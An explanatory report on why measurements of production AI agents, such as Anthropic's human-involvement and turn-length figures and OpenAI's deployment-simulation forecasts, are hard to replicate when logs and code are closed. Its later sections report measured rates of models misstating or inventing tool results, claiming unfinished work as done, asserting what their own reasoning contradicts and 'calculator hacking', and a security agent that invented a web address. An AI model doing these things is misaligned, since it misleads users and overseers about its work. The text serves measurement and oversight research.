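# Replicating measurements of AI agents in production when the code and logs are closed

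## What is measured, and what would replicating it mean?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs code, searches files, calls other software or sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next action. A production agent does real work for real users. The organisation that runs it, called the operator, keeps a log of each run (also called a trace, transcript or trajectory), which contains the prompts, the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies. Some companies now publish statistics from these logs on how long agents work unattended, how often a person steps in, and how much harm a mistaken action could do. Laboratory tests cannot produce these statistics, because the figures depend on what users ask for and how closely users watch the agent. Yet researchers outside the company can rarely repeat the calculations.

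Two further layers of software, the harness and the instrument, stand between the model and a published figure. The harness is the software around the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the part that provides the control loop, executes the tools and manages turns; it commonly also holds the standing instructions, the permissions and the agent's memory. If the same model runs in two harnesses and only one asks the user before every command, the two agents will look quite different in any statistic about human involvement. The instrument is everything that turns logs into a number: the sampling rule, the filters, the aggregation code and, very often, a judge model. A judge model is a language model that labels logs (as "human involved" or "irreversible", for example) according to a written prompt. The input corpus is the body of logs that analysts apply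 the instrument to.

### A study of agents at work

All of these parts appear in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It defines an agent simply as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. It draws on two sets of logs, each with something the other lacks.

One dataset comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Because Anthropic built the product, it can link requests together and follow a piece of work from start to finish. The other comes from the public API, through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude. Thousands of customers in many trades use the API, but Anthropic does not know how they have built their agents and cannot reliably join separate requests into one session. It therefore analysed 998,481 randomly drawn tool calls individually, each with the system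 prompt (the customer's standing instructions to the model) and the conversation up to that moment as context.

The best-known result is that the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks the user a question, or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, measured as a seven-day rolling average. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th also stayed about the same, so the increase was limited to a very small share of turns. Anthropic reports that the longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January, and suggests this may be because the user base doubled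 and the holidays, when people worked on hobby projects, ended.

The same logs were used to measure supervision. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

The percentages most relevant to safety come from the API sample. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73% of calls. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

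### How a log becomes a percentage

The meaning of those sentences depends heavily on the word "appeared", and tracing the 73% from the log to the published figure helps show how much.

The 73% figure comes from a random sample of 998,481, so its random sampling error is very small. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 998,481), or about 0.0009, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If Anthropic drew a second random million from the same traffic and treated it in the same way, it would get 73% again and learn almost nothing. Any doubt about the figure must therefore come from something other than random sampling error.

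The result depends partly on the unit of measurement. Anthropic sampled tool calls rather than agents or customers, and warns that deployments with long strings of calls therefore weigh more than those that finish in a few. Suppose one coding agent makes 200 calls with nobody watching, and ten booking agents make two calls each while a person watches. It would be correct to report human involvement as either 9% of calls (20 of 220) or 91% of agents (10 of 11).

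The Claude Code figures cover "interactive" use, which the February post does not define. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on some 400,000 sessions, excludes work run through other companies' code editors or through software development kits. It also excludes "headless" runs, in which a user or a program issues a single prompt and no conversation follows. It adds that non-interactive use of this kind makes up a substantial share of activity. If the February post used a similar filter, the turn-length figure omits many unattended runs, which are important for measuring autonomy.

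Then the judge model labels what remains. Anthropic's fullest recent description of this step is in *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which covers a tool named Anthropic Insights. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, which the company calls facets. Some facets are open-ended ("what task is the user working on?"), and others offer a choice or ask for a number. Ordinary code can compute a few without a model, such as the count of human messages. Turn length also needs no model, since a clock is enough, but for the February study Claude had to infer human involvement from the text around a call. Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 with no fixed criteria for each level, so Anthropic treats the scores as good for comparing actions and not as measurements in their own right.

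The wording of a facet is as much a part of the instrument as the code is. In the 2026 pilot behind the August appendix, outside research groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic removed one facet from a group's results because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

For the February post, privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they validated Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Their manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none, for example when the text included a user's message that the agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore asks readers to treat its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A footnote describes the 80% figure as an upper bound on calls with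 direct human oversight, but the body of the post presents 80% as the share with any kind of safeguard and 73% as the share with a human in the loop. The post refers readers to its appendix for the precise definitions.

The 73% may well be too high as a measure of the human involvement visible in the logs, as "upper bound" implies, but too low as a measure of how often a person checks the work at some point. Anthropic also says that an agent which looks autonomous at the API may have a person reviewing its work downstream, where the company cannot see it. The judge also cannot separate production from testing. Several of the riskiest groups of actions look like security tests, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

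Validation works differently where people may read the logs. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a judge model estimate how long its staff's coding tasks would have taken without AI. It published the prompt and compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members made 26 of these by judging their own transcripts, and one staff member made the other eight using only the code changes and issue reports that came out of the sessions. The sample is tiny, but most of the estimates came from people who knew what had happened in the session they were judging.

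Aggregation turns labels into tallies, averages and percentiles. For open-ended answers, software also groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each. In February the analysts then manually merged some of the clusters of reasons for stopping and edited their names. In the last step, suppression, the tool drops any cluster with too few calls or customers so that no individual can be identified. This need not change an overall share such as the 73%, but it does change the published picture of what agents do, and Anthropic concedes that tasks performed by only a handful of customers will not appear. In the August pilot, staff also reviewed the remaining clusters. For the run on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, they redacted or removed 1.8% of the clusters, covering 2.96% of conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, so a rare use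 that appears in one year's release may be missing from the next even if it is just as common.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

Repeating a figure like this can mean several things, and the standard terms come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproduction means obtaining consistent results from the same input data with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replication means asking the same scientific question again with newly gathered data and seeing whether the results agree, given the uncertainty in the thing under study. Generalisability refers to whether a result carries over to other populations or settings.

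To reproduce the 73%, someone would run the same judge model with the same prompt on the same 998,481 tool calls and tally the answers. The result might not match exactly, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. The National Academies accept agreement within a stated range where exact agreement is unreasonable, and they ask researchers to share the intermediate results of any step that cannot be reproduced in principle. Here those results are the judge's labels, one for each call, and an outsider who had them could at least check the arithmetic.

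A successful reproduction would show that the published number follows from the data and the method, but not that the number is right. The National Academies point out that an undetected error in code produces the same wrong answer on the second run. Similarly, the judge that incorrectly identified humans as present would presumably repeat that error.

Replication is a more demanding test. A second team would take other logs, perhaps from another model provider or a later month, apply comparable definitions, and check whether a human still appears in about three calls out of four. Whether it succeeds or fails, a single replication does not settle whether the original result was correct, since the world may have changed or the two studies may have differed in some way that neither team noticed.

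A robustness check lies between the two. The analyst keeps the original data but changes a choice that could reasonably have been made differently. The summary of the 2019 report does not define the term, but it notes that a researcher's sensible decisions about cleaning a dataset can change the result. For the API figures, an analyst could count each customer once, leave out suspected security tests, use a different judge model, or define "in the loop" more strictly. Any of these might change the 73% figure by far more than a tenth of a percentage point.

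If a company's logs are closed, outsiders can't reproduce its results or check their robustness, however fully it describes its method. Anyone with their own logs could, in principle, attempt a replication. If the instrument is closed too, they can still get a result, but they can't tell whether any difference from the company's result comes from the agents or from the measurement.

This has already happened with turn length. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured it in different closed data, combining Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records from the vendor's client companies, and found a median of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The similar medians are weak evidence of agreement, because Jellyfish counts a turn as a run of active minutes between human inputs and adds one minute to the difference between end and start, which makes 1 minute the lowest possible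 value. The 99.9th percentiles differ by a factor of two, but Jellyfish's longest turns include idle time. One agent was recorded as running for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. The trend data also run from mid-March to late April 2026, after newer models had come out, and the users all belong to companies that buy a particular analytics product. Definition, period and population could each account for some of the 94 minutes. Finding out how much would require applying one definition to both sets of logs, and no outsider has either set.

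The data a replicator needs also depends on the figure. *TraceLab* (2026) released a public record of coding-agent sessions that includes timestamps, token usage and character counts but omits user messages and tool text. Anyone can compute turn length from the timestamps, given a definition of it. SyFI, a University of Washington project that publishes such traces, gives a detailed definition that includes waits for tools and stops the clock before the human's next pause. Replicating the 73% share of calls with a human in the loop requires reading the conversation, which this release doesn't allow. That text is the most sensitive part of a log and the hardest to release.

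### What a replicator needs

The National Academies ask researchers to provide their data, methods (ideally in executable form) and computing environment. They also ask researchers to report their decisions about which data to exclude, when they made their analytic choices, and whether the study was exploratory or confirmatory. They make an exception for nonpublic data, and acknowledge that some instruments contain proprietary processing that even the investigator cannot inspect. Anthropic's study can fairly claim the exception for its logs, which settles whether the company has met the standard but doesn't help a reader check the 73%.

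To replicate a measurement of a production agent, researchers also need to know which version of the system was studied, and the 2019 list covers this only loosely. Anthropic argues that the autonomy seen in practice comes from the model, the user and the product together, and says that Claude Code's efficiency improves daily. A researcher who tests "Claude Code" six months later is therefore testing a different system under the same name. The API figures are even harder to replicate because the harnesses behind them belong to customers, and Anthropic cannot describe them either.

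The population matters for similar reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, which by itself could shift a percentile. The post also reports that human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, but this result comes from Anthropic's employees, whom outsiders cannot sample.

The study is fairly open about its instrument. The February post says that its PDF appendix contains the full prompts for complexity, human involvement, risk and autonomy, as well as the definitions, the validation of the safeguard figures and the turn lengths at other percentiles. A second operator could apply those prompts to its own logs. However, the post names the judge only as "Claude", and the same prompts can produce different results on different models. By June Anthropic was naming the version, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The February post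 also says little about the order in which the analysis was done. It gives a sensible reason for looking at the 99.9th percentile, that the longest turns reflect the most ambitious uses, but it does not say whether the analysts chose that percentile before or after they saw that most of the others were flat.

| What a replicator needs | What the February study exposes | What stays closed or unstated | What the gap blocks |
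|---|---|---|---|
| Input corpus | Sources and sample size: 998,481 API tool calls; all interactive Claude Code use for turn length | The logs themselves, and the judge's label for each call | Reproduction and robustness checks |
| Instrument | Labelling prompts, definitions and validation notes, in the PDF appendix | The aggregation code; the post gives no version for the judge model | Reproduction; in a replication, telling a different world from a different measure |
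| System version | Product, provider and dates | Day-to-day changes to Claude Code; API customers' harnesses, which Anthropic cannot see either | Replication on a like system |
| Population and denominator | Units (turns, sessions, tool calls) and the approximate period | Who the users and customers are, and how many calls each contributes | Matching a new sample to the old; recounting by customer or by agent |
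| Record of analysis choices | Some decisions, such as hand-merged clusters and the exclusion of small ones | Which alternatives the analysts tried, and when they settled on the published ones | Robustness checks; telling an exploratory finding from a confirmatory one |

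## Why can the code and logs not be published?

Operators don't publish material for five main reasons: personal data, customer contracts, trade secrets, security, and prior deletion. These reasons don't all apply to the same material. For example, user privacy justifies withholding conversations, but not the code that counts them. It therefore helps to ask whether each reason makes the input corpus, the instrument or the system under study unavailable.

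### Personal data

The logs cannot be published whole because they contain personal data. The obvious remedy is to delete the names and publish the rest, and a dataset that Anthropic released in December 2025 has become a test of how well that works. It contains transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic had redacted some details.

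In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists. One language model picked out the 24 of 125 transcripts that mentioned a published work. A second model with web search then looked for publications that fitted each project, ranked them and rated its confidence. Li repeated the search until no new "very high" confidence match appeared, and compared the transcripts with the publications by hand. Seven transcripts had a "very high" match and Li confirmed six, which is 25% of those searched and about 5% of all the scientists. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the matches were to a thesis, which has one author, while a match to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee was.

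Two later studies tried to identify people from the same transcripts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) ran its own agent on 33 of the scientists. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names right and two wrong. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 transcripts and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. It found matches for 43 transcripts, or 3.4%. For 27 of these, an agent could find the person by looking for public work that fitted the description, without being told to identify anyone. Safeguards that make a model refuse to identify people would not have stopped these searches.

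None of the three teams had a list of the real interviewees, so these are counts of convincing matches. Lermen and colleagues concede that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their result or of Li's. Repeated runs won't catch a plausible mistake that an agent makes every time.

Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. They then masked named entities (people, places, organisations) with Presidio, Microsoft's redaction software. At least one of 12 model configurations still identified the person in 85.3% of the 143 test transcripts. The test set contained only transcripts from which some model had identified the person before masking, so the rate doesn't apply to the general public, but it does show how little masking helps people who are already exposed. The clues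 are mostly in ordinary phrasing, such as a job described together with a project and a time span. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but a log that contains invented facts is a poor basis for checking what an agent did.

These percentages may not carry over to agent logs, which none of the studies tested. The interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project, which invites identifying detail, but a coding agent's log can contain the project itself. Another way to publish a corpus is with participants' consent, which Anthropic relied on here. It told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that its redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent is harder to get for agent logs, since an agent that handles someone's email also reads messages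 from people who never consented.

### Customer contracts and trade secrets

Contracts also block publication of the corpus, even where it contains nothing personal. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company is only the "data processor" for its API, meaning that it handles the data on its customers' behalf. When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the cloud provider is the processor instead. Anthropic could hardly publish the tool calls behind its 73% figure for human involvement without permission from a great many customers, and customers with more to hide might well be less likely to agree.

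Trade secrecy mainly keeps companies from publishing the system. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 deployed agents. It found that 70% of the deployed agents relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model without training its weights further. If competitors all rent the same few models, much of what distinguishes one company's agent must be in its harness (the prompts, tools and workflow), which a replicator needs. Seventeen of the 20 teams also used closed models, so they could not publish the model even if they were willing to publish everything they owned.

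Pan and colleagues report that because production agents are proprietary, they were limited in which companies would take part, and they anonymised all 20 cases. Anonymity may have persuaded some companies to talk, but it also prevents a second team from studying the same agents.

### When the secret is the system

Security concerns can prevent publication of both the data and the system. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, September 2026) gives the clearest account of this, based on 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts and built an agent called the Companion. For each alert, it queried the centre's logs and outside threat databases, traced the device involved and drafted a report. The analyst then decided how to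 close the ticket. The Companion could read the centre's systems but not change them, and its models ran on a machine inside the centre so that sensitive data never left the network.

The results cover 108 tickets that six analysts chose to run through the Companion between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts used some or all of its text in 98 of their closing reports (91%). They agreed with its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) in 72 cases (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%).

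Two researchers produced these figures with a codebook of 30 yes-or-no codes, such as "text used verbatim". They finalized the codebook using 30 tickets, coded the other 78 independently, and agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 decisions. A standard software library also scored how similar each draft was to the report the analyst filed.

Banstola and colleagues say in their open-science statement that they release the codebook and the frequency of every code. They withhold the transcripts, tool responses, screenshots and tickets. These contain live security data and incident descriptions, and their non-disclosure agreement with the centre forbids sharing them. Ethics-board rules protect material such as their field notes.

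The researchers also withhold the source code and the system prompts. The prompts set out which sources the Companion consults for each type of alert, what evidence is enough, and when to abandon a line of inquiry. The code shows which of the centre's systems the tools connect to. Together, the prompts and code would reveal what the centre can and cannot detect, which an intruder could use to avoid detection. The researchers add that without these details, the system would no longer resemble the one they built and evaluated.

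This last point seriously limits redaction as a general remedy. Redaction works when the sensitive detail doesn't affect the result. For example, blacking out a student's name in a ticket doesn't change whether the analyst kept the draft. In the Companion's prompts, however, the sensitive detail is the rule the agent follows. If someone replaced the real stopping rule with a harmless invented one, the program would still run, but its results would be evidence about a different agent. The same would be true of an agent that screens payments for fraud.

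In the study's own data, such changes seem to matter. The median similarity between draft and filed report was 69.8% for the 38 tickets run under the original default prompt, 94.2% for the 15 run under a revised default that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2% for the 55 run under prompts the analysts had written themselves. The prompts were not randomly assigned, so differences between analysts or tickets may partly explain the gaps. A replicator with a redacted prompt would still not know which median to compare a new result with.

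Some of the information that shaped the results was never in the code or logs. The analysts closed 26 alerts as benign that the Companion had called uncertain, and 15 of these had the same signature, a web address typical of a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students on this network often set up such tunnels. The Companion had no tool for finding this out, and a replicator could not learn it from the code and logs even if they were released in full.

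Redaction works better when a claim depends on how records relate to each other. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five automated agent processes that help develop MewDesign, a commercial design product. The processes coordinate through records on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and a human approval applies to one exact version of that code. In the episode the paper describes most fully, a new version appeared after the approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of the old approval and test results. The released trace replaces the version identifiers with aliases that still show which versions match, so a reader can see why reuse was blocked without seeing any code.

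Readers can't check the trace against the repository, though, because Pang and colleagues cannot release the raw repository, deployment, operational and customer records. They name this confidentiality as a limit on external replication. Besides the trace and the operating rules, they provide only totals. There were 50 coordination records across 26 work items. Five proposed code changes were locked for testing, of which three went on to a test release and two stopped. The system's main designer extracted and analysed all of this, and every author is affiliated with the company.

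### Logs that no longer exist

Once logs are deleted, even the operator can't use them. Under the terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except where the customer controls the storage, a special agreement applies, or the company needs the data to enforce its usage policy or meet legal duties. If these terms applied to the February sample and no exception covered it, Anthropic deleted the 998,481 tool calls within about a month. It could still recount the judge model's labels if it kept them, but it couldn't try a different judge on the same calls.

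Retention periods also differ between users. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for five years if a consumer allows its use for model improvement. The standard period for commercial users, and for consumers who refuse, is 30 days. Anyone who re-ran an analysis a year later would therefore be studying mostly consumers who had opted in, a different population from the original one. Turn length may be easier to re-measure than human involvement, because a company can keep the timestamps after it deletes the text. Claude Code also saves transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default, and a user who extends that period may end up with a longer record than Anthropic has.

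Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not store their data after sending the reply, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Any study of this traffic therefore has to label it while the request is being processed. Anthropic does keep the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often a classifier flagged a conversation. But unless the conversation was stored under one of those exceptions, Anthropic can't go back and check whether the flag was correct.

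Data-retention terms change quickly. According to a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from 9 June 2026, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by 2 September the company was backing away from the requirement with the launch of the 5.1 versions. Enterprises had complained that it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. Customers with the most sensitive work are thus pressing for the deletion that makes re-analysis impossible. An operator can partly get around this by running several judges and several definitions before the logs expire, and keeping all the labels.

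### Necessary and convenient secrecy

A company that withholds data on security grounds may also want to hide unflattering results. An operator that found its judge model mislabelling a third of the logs would have a strong incentive to call the error rate confidential, and outsiders could not tell whether security was the real reason. Banstola and colleagues note that several vendors claim to sell agents for security centres, but that there is little documentation beyond marketing material on how these products work.

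The best way to guard against a pretext is to ask, for each withheld item, who could use it to hurt whom. The answer has to be more specific than "it is sensitive", for example "an intruder could learn which alerts we ignore". If the harm is real, the next question is whether a coarser version of the item would avoid it.

| Item | Harm from releasing it | When secrecy is justified | What could be released instead |
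|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling prompt | Hard to find any, for a question such as "was a human involved?" | The prompt belongs to a misuse detector, and users could learn to evade it | The definition of each label, with invented examples |
| Denominator | Usually none | The count reveals one customer's activity or a person's identity | A rounded figure or a range |
| Judge's error rates | None for ordinary labels | Rates for each type of attack show which ones get through | One overall rate |
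| Agent's system prompt | Depends on the task | The prompt contains the rules of a defence | The parts that deal with layout and tone |

An operator that publishes a success rate but withholds the error rate of the judge that produced it can't plausibly cite customer privacy as the reason, because both rates are aggregates from the same logs.

The security centre study does well on these tests. It reports the codebook, the denominator and the agreement between coders, along with results unfavourable to the Companion. Analysts deleted the Companion's recommended action in 34 of the 108 tickets, and in one ticket it had invented a suspicious web address. All of this was published under a strict non-disclosure agreement, which makes it hard for other operators to argue that security forbids such figures. The study could perhaps also have included the instructions added to the default prompt,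 since they changed only the report layout and would presumably not help an intruder. But even a denominator carries some risk. The study gives the number of tickets per analyst and mentions that one analyst left a week after the Companion arrived, so a colleague could probably guess who that was.

Re-identification studies are a harder case because the methods they test could be used to identify real people. Lermen and colleagues withhold their agent, prompts and tool settings, and Wen and Li withhold their synthetic transcripts and the answers. Li also withholds the detailed prompts, but argues that publishing the study adds little risk because the tools are widely available and motivated attackers could find the method themselves. If that is right, withholding the prompts protects the participants only modestly and makes the success rates harder to check.

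Confidentiality explains why outsiders can't read the company's records in *Loop Engineering*, but not why the system's designer did the extraction and analysis. A colleague bound by the same duties, or an outside researcher under a confidentiality agreement, could have coded the 50 records a second time. The company could then have published how often the two codings agreed without releasing any logs.

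## What does it show when a repeat gives a different number?

When a colleague recodes the same 50 records, any disagreement must come from the coding, but a repeat on different logs can give a different number for several reasons. Suppose one operator reports that its agent misstates what it has done in 190 of every 100,000 replies, and a second operator finds 140. The second agent may be more honest, but its users may also give it easier work, its harness may catch failed steps before the agent reports on them, or the second operator's judge model may flag fewer of the same replies. The attribution problem is that the two figures alone don't show whether the gap comes from the users, the system, the instrument or the behaviour under study.

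Researchers normally separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. If both judges label the same logs, any gap between their results comes from the judges. Having both agents answer the same requests rules out differences between users. But each of these tests requires logs, code or an agent that an operator keeps closed, so an outside reader can't tell which of at least four possible causes produced the difference.

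### How the judge changes the rate

The instrument's contribution is the easiest to work out on paper. Let p be the true rate of a behaviour, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags) and c its specificity (the share of clean cases that it correctly leaves alone). The measured rate is then:

observed = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

The first term is the real cases that the judge catches, and the second is the clean cases that it flags by mistake.

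If the true rate is 0.1%, there are 100 cases in 100,000 replies, and a judge with 90% sensitivity catches 90 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,900 clean replies, and the operator reports about 190 cases. If its specificity is 99.95%, it wrongly flags about 50, and the operator reports about 140. The two operators above could therefore have agents that behave identically. With 100,000 replies each, a significance test would rule out chance as the explanation for the gap, but it couldn't show that the judges caused all of it.

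The same arithmetic limits what a reader can infer from one figure. At a sensitivity of 90%, an observed rate of 190 per 100,000 fits a true rate of 211 if the judge never raises a false alarm, and a true rate of zero if its specificity is 99.81%. An operator that knows the sensitivity s and specificity c can calculate the true rate, p = (observed + c − 1) / (s + c − 1). But measuring c precisely enough takes a large sample of replies known to be clean. In a sample of 10,000, a judge with a specificity of 99.9% would be expected to raise about ten false flags, and one with 99.95% about five. In a sample of 500, either judge would most likely raise none.

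Specificity matters much less for common behaviours. If a judge correctly flagged all of Anthropic's tool calls that involved a human, but also flagged 10% of those that didn't, the true share behind the reported 73% would be 70%.

Using the same judge for both models reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. With the 99.9% judge, a doubling of the true rate from 100 to 200 per 100,000 would raise the observed rate by only 47%, from 190 to 280. Even the direction of the change could be wrong if the judge is less accurate on one model than the other, which could happen if a new model words its mistakes differently.

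Errors in the instrument can also be much cruder. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents use tools to change a database and a scoring function compares the result with a reference solution. The function runs the reference solution on the same database and does not restore the earlier contents afterward. Chen's software scored each run a second time after the session had ended, so this second scoring compared the reference solution with itself. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls from 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. The fault appeared only when the two programs were combined, so Chen does not claim that the benchmark's own software inflates scores. A reader with only the original scores probably could not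 have discovered the fault.

A repeat can also give a different number because the list of permitted answers has changed. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had one model play a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete or unreachable. It made one of those two claims in 38 of 40 games. Bronder then added a third verdict, "incomplete", and ran the same four game worlds again. This time the model made one of the original two claims in 7 of 40 games, and 28 ended as incomplete. A judge prompt that allows only yes or no on whether a human was involved may similarly turn doubtful cases into firm ones. Bronder also found that repeated runs of one fixed configuration gave unstable mixes of verdicts in three of the four worlds, so a repeat can differ even when nobody has changed anything. The study used a single constructed game, and Bronder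 doesn't expect the effect sizes to carry over to other settings.

### An operator repeats its own measurement

An operator can hold fixed most of the things that an outsider can't. OpenAI has tried this with a method called deployment simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in production. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

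1. Analysts draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment meant to resemble production.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The analysts fix a judge prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often the judge flags it. That share is the forecast.
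5. After release, they run the same judge prompts on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates.

The last step helps with the attribution problem because one company measures the same thing twice with the same judge. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 behaviours and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

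OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so that a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically appear as about 15 or 7. The errors in individual categories vary widely. These are four of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
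| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for invented tool results was within 5% of the actual rate, which had tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

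### Where the error came from

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues added a run in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own production traffic. They could then compare three rates for each behaviour: those from the original forecast (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations), the new run (GPT-5.4 on its own conversations), and real use.

The original forecast and the new run use the same model and environment, so any gap between them comes from the conversations. The new run and real use have the same model and source of conversations, so if the simulation were faithful, their rates would match apart from chance. They often didn't, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. By that estimate, the environment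 contributed at least a factor of eight to the calculator-hacking error. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

OpenAI attributes much of this to an engineering fault. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their sampling pipeline (the software that generates the replies) differed from the one used in production, and say they have since addressed it. This is plausible, particularly for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. But they don't report the 20 ChatGPT rates again with the corrected pipeline, so the explanation hasn't been tested on the figures that prompted it. They also concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

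OpenAI failed to recover some of its own rates even though it had the model, the conversations, the judge and the code. It could at least locate the problem by running the intermediate comparison. An outsider who saw only the 1.7 and the 35.2 would probably have concluded that users had changed or that the model had got worse after release. Outsiders can run only a weaker version of the method, which starts from public chats.

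The comparison doesn't test the judge. The same judge labelled both sides, so a good forecast predicts what the judge will flag, which may not be what the model did. The low rates do limit false alarms. If the judge flags 35.2 replies per 100,000, it can't be wrongly flagging more than about 35 per 100,000 clean ones. Its specificity must therefore be at least 99.96%, but most of those flags could in principle still be wrong.

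### The same model in different weeks

A repeat can also differ because a deployed model's measured behaviour changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in a behaviour's weekly rate within a deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments. A change of model made the bigger difference only among the behaviours that varied most (above the 75th percentile).

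They warn that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments during a deployment confound this analysis. A model may appear to drift because OpenAI changed its instructions. OpenAI can look up when it changed the prompt, but an outsider sees the same model name before and after.

Chance may also explain some of the variation. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over a little more than seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. If each conversation contributed one reply, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would produce about three flags a week, and chance could easily double or halve that number. The study excluded weeks with unusually small samples, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

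A second team that measures a model a month after the first should expect a somewhat different number. If the gap is no larger than the model's usual variation from week to week, it is poor evidence that the original figure was wrong. But the second team needs to know that variation to make the comparison, and operators usually publish only a single figure for a whole period.

### Agents need their surroundings

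Simulating a chat takes little more than its text, but an agent's next action also depends on what its tools return, and those results depend on files, services and network connections that have changed since the original run. OpenAI can't solve this by giving an unreleased model access to live systems, because the model might cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. GPT-5.5 acted as the agent and GPT-5.4 generated the tool results. For each run, a separate judge based on GPT-5.4 saw two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without extra information, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all the information the researchers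 could supply, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The extra information consisted of:

- the original run, so that an identical tool call could get the identical result;
- the codebase as it stood at the time, including files that the developer had not yet added to version control;
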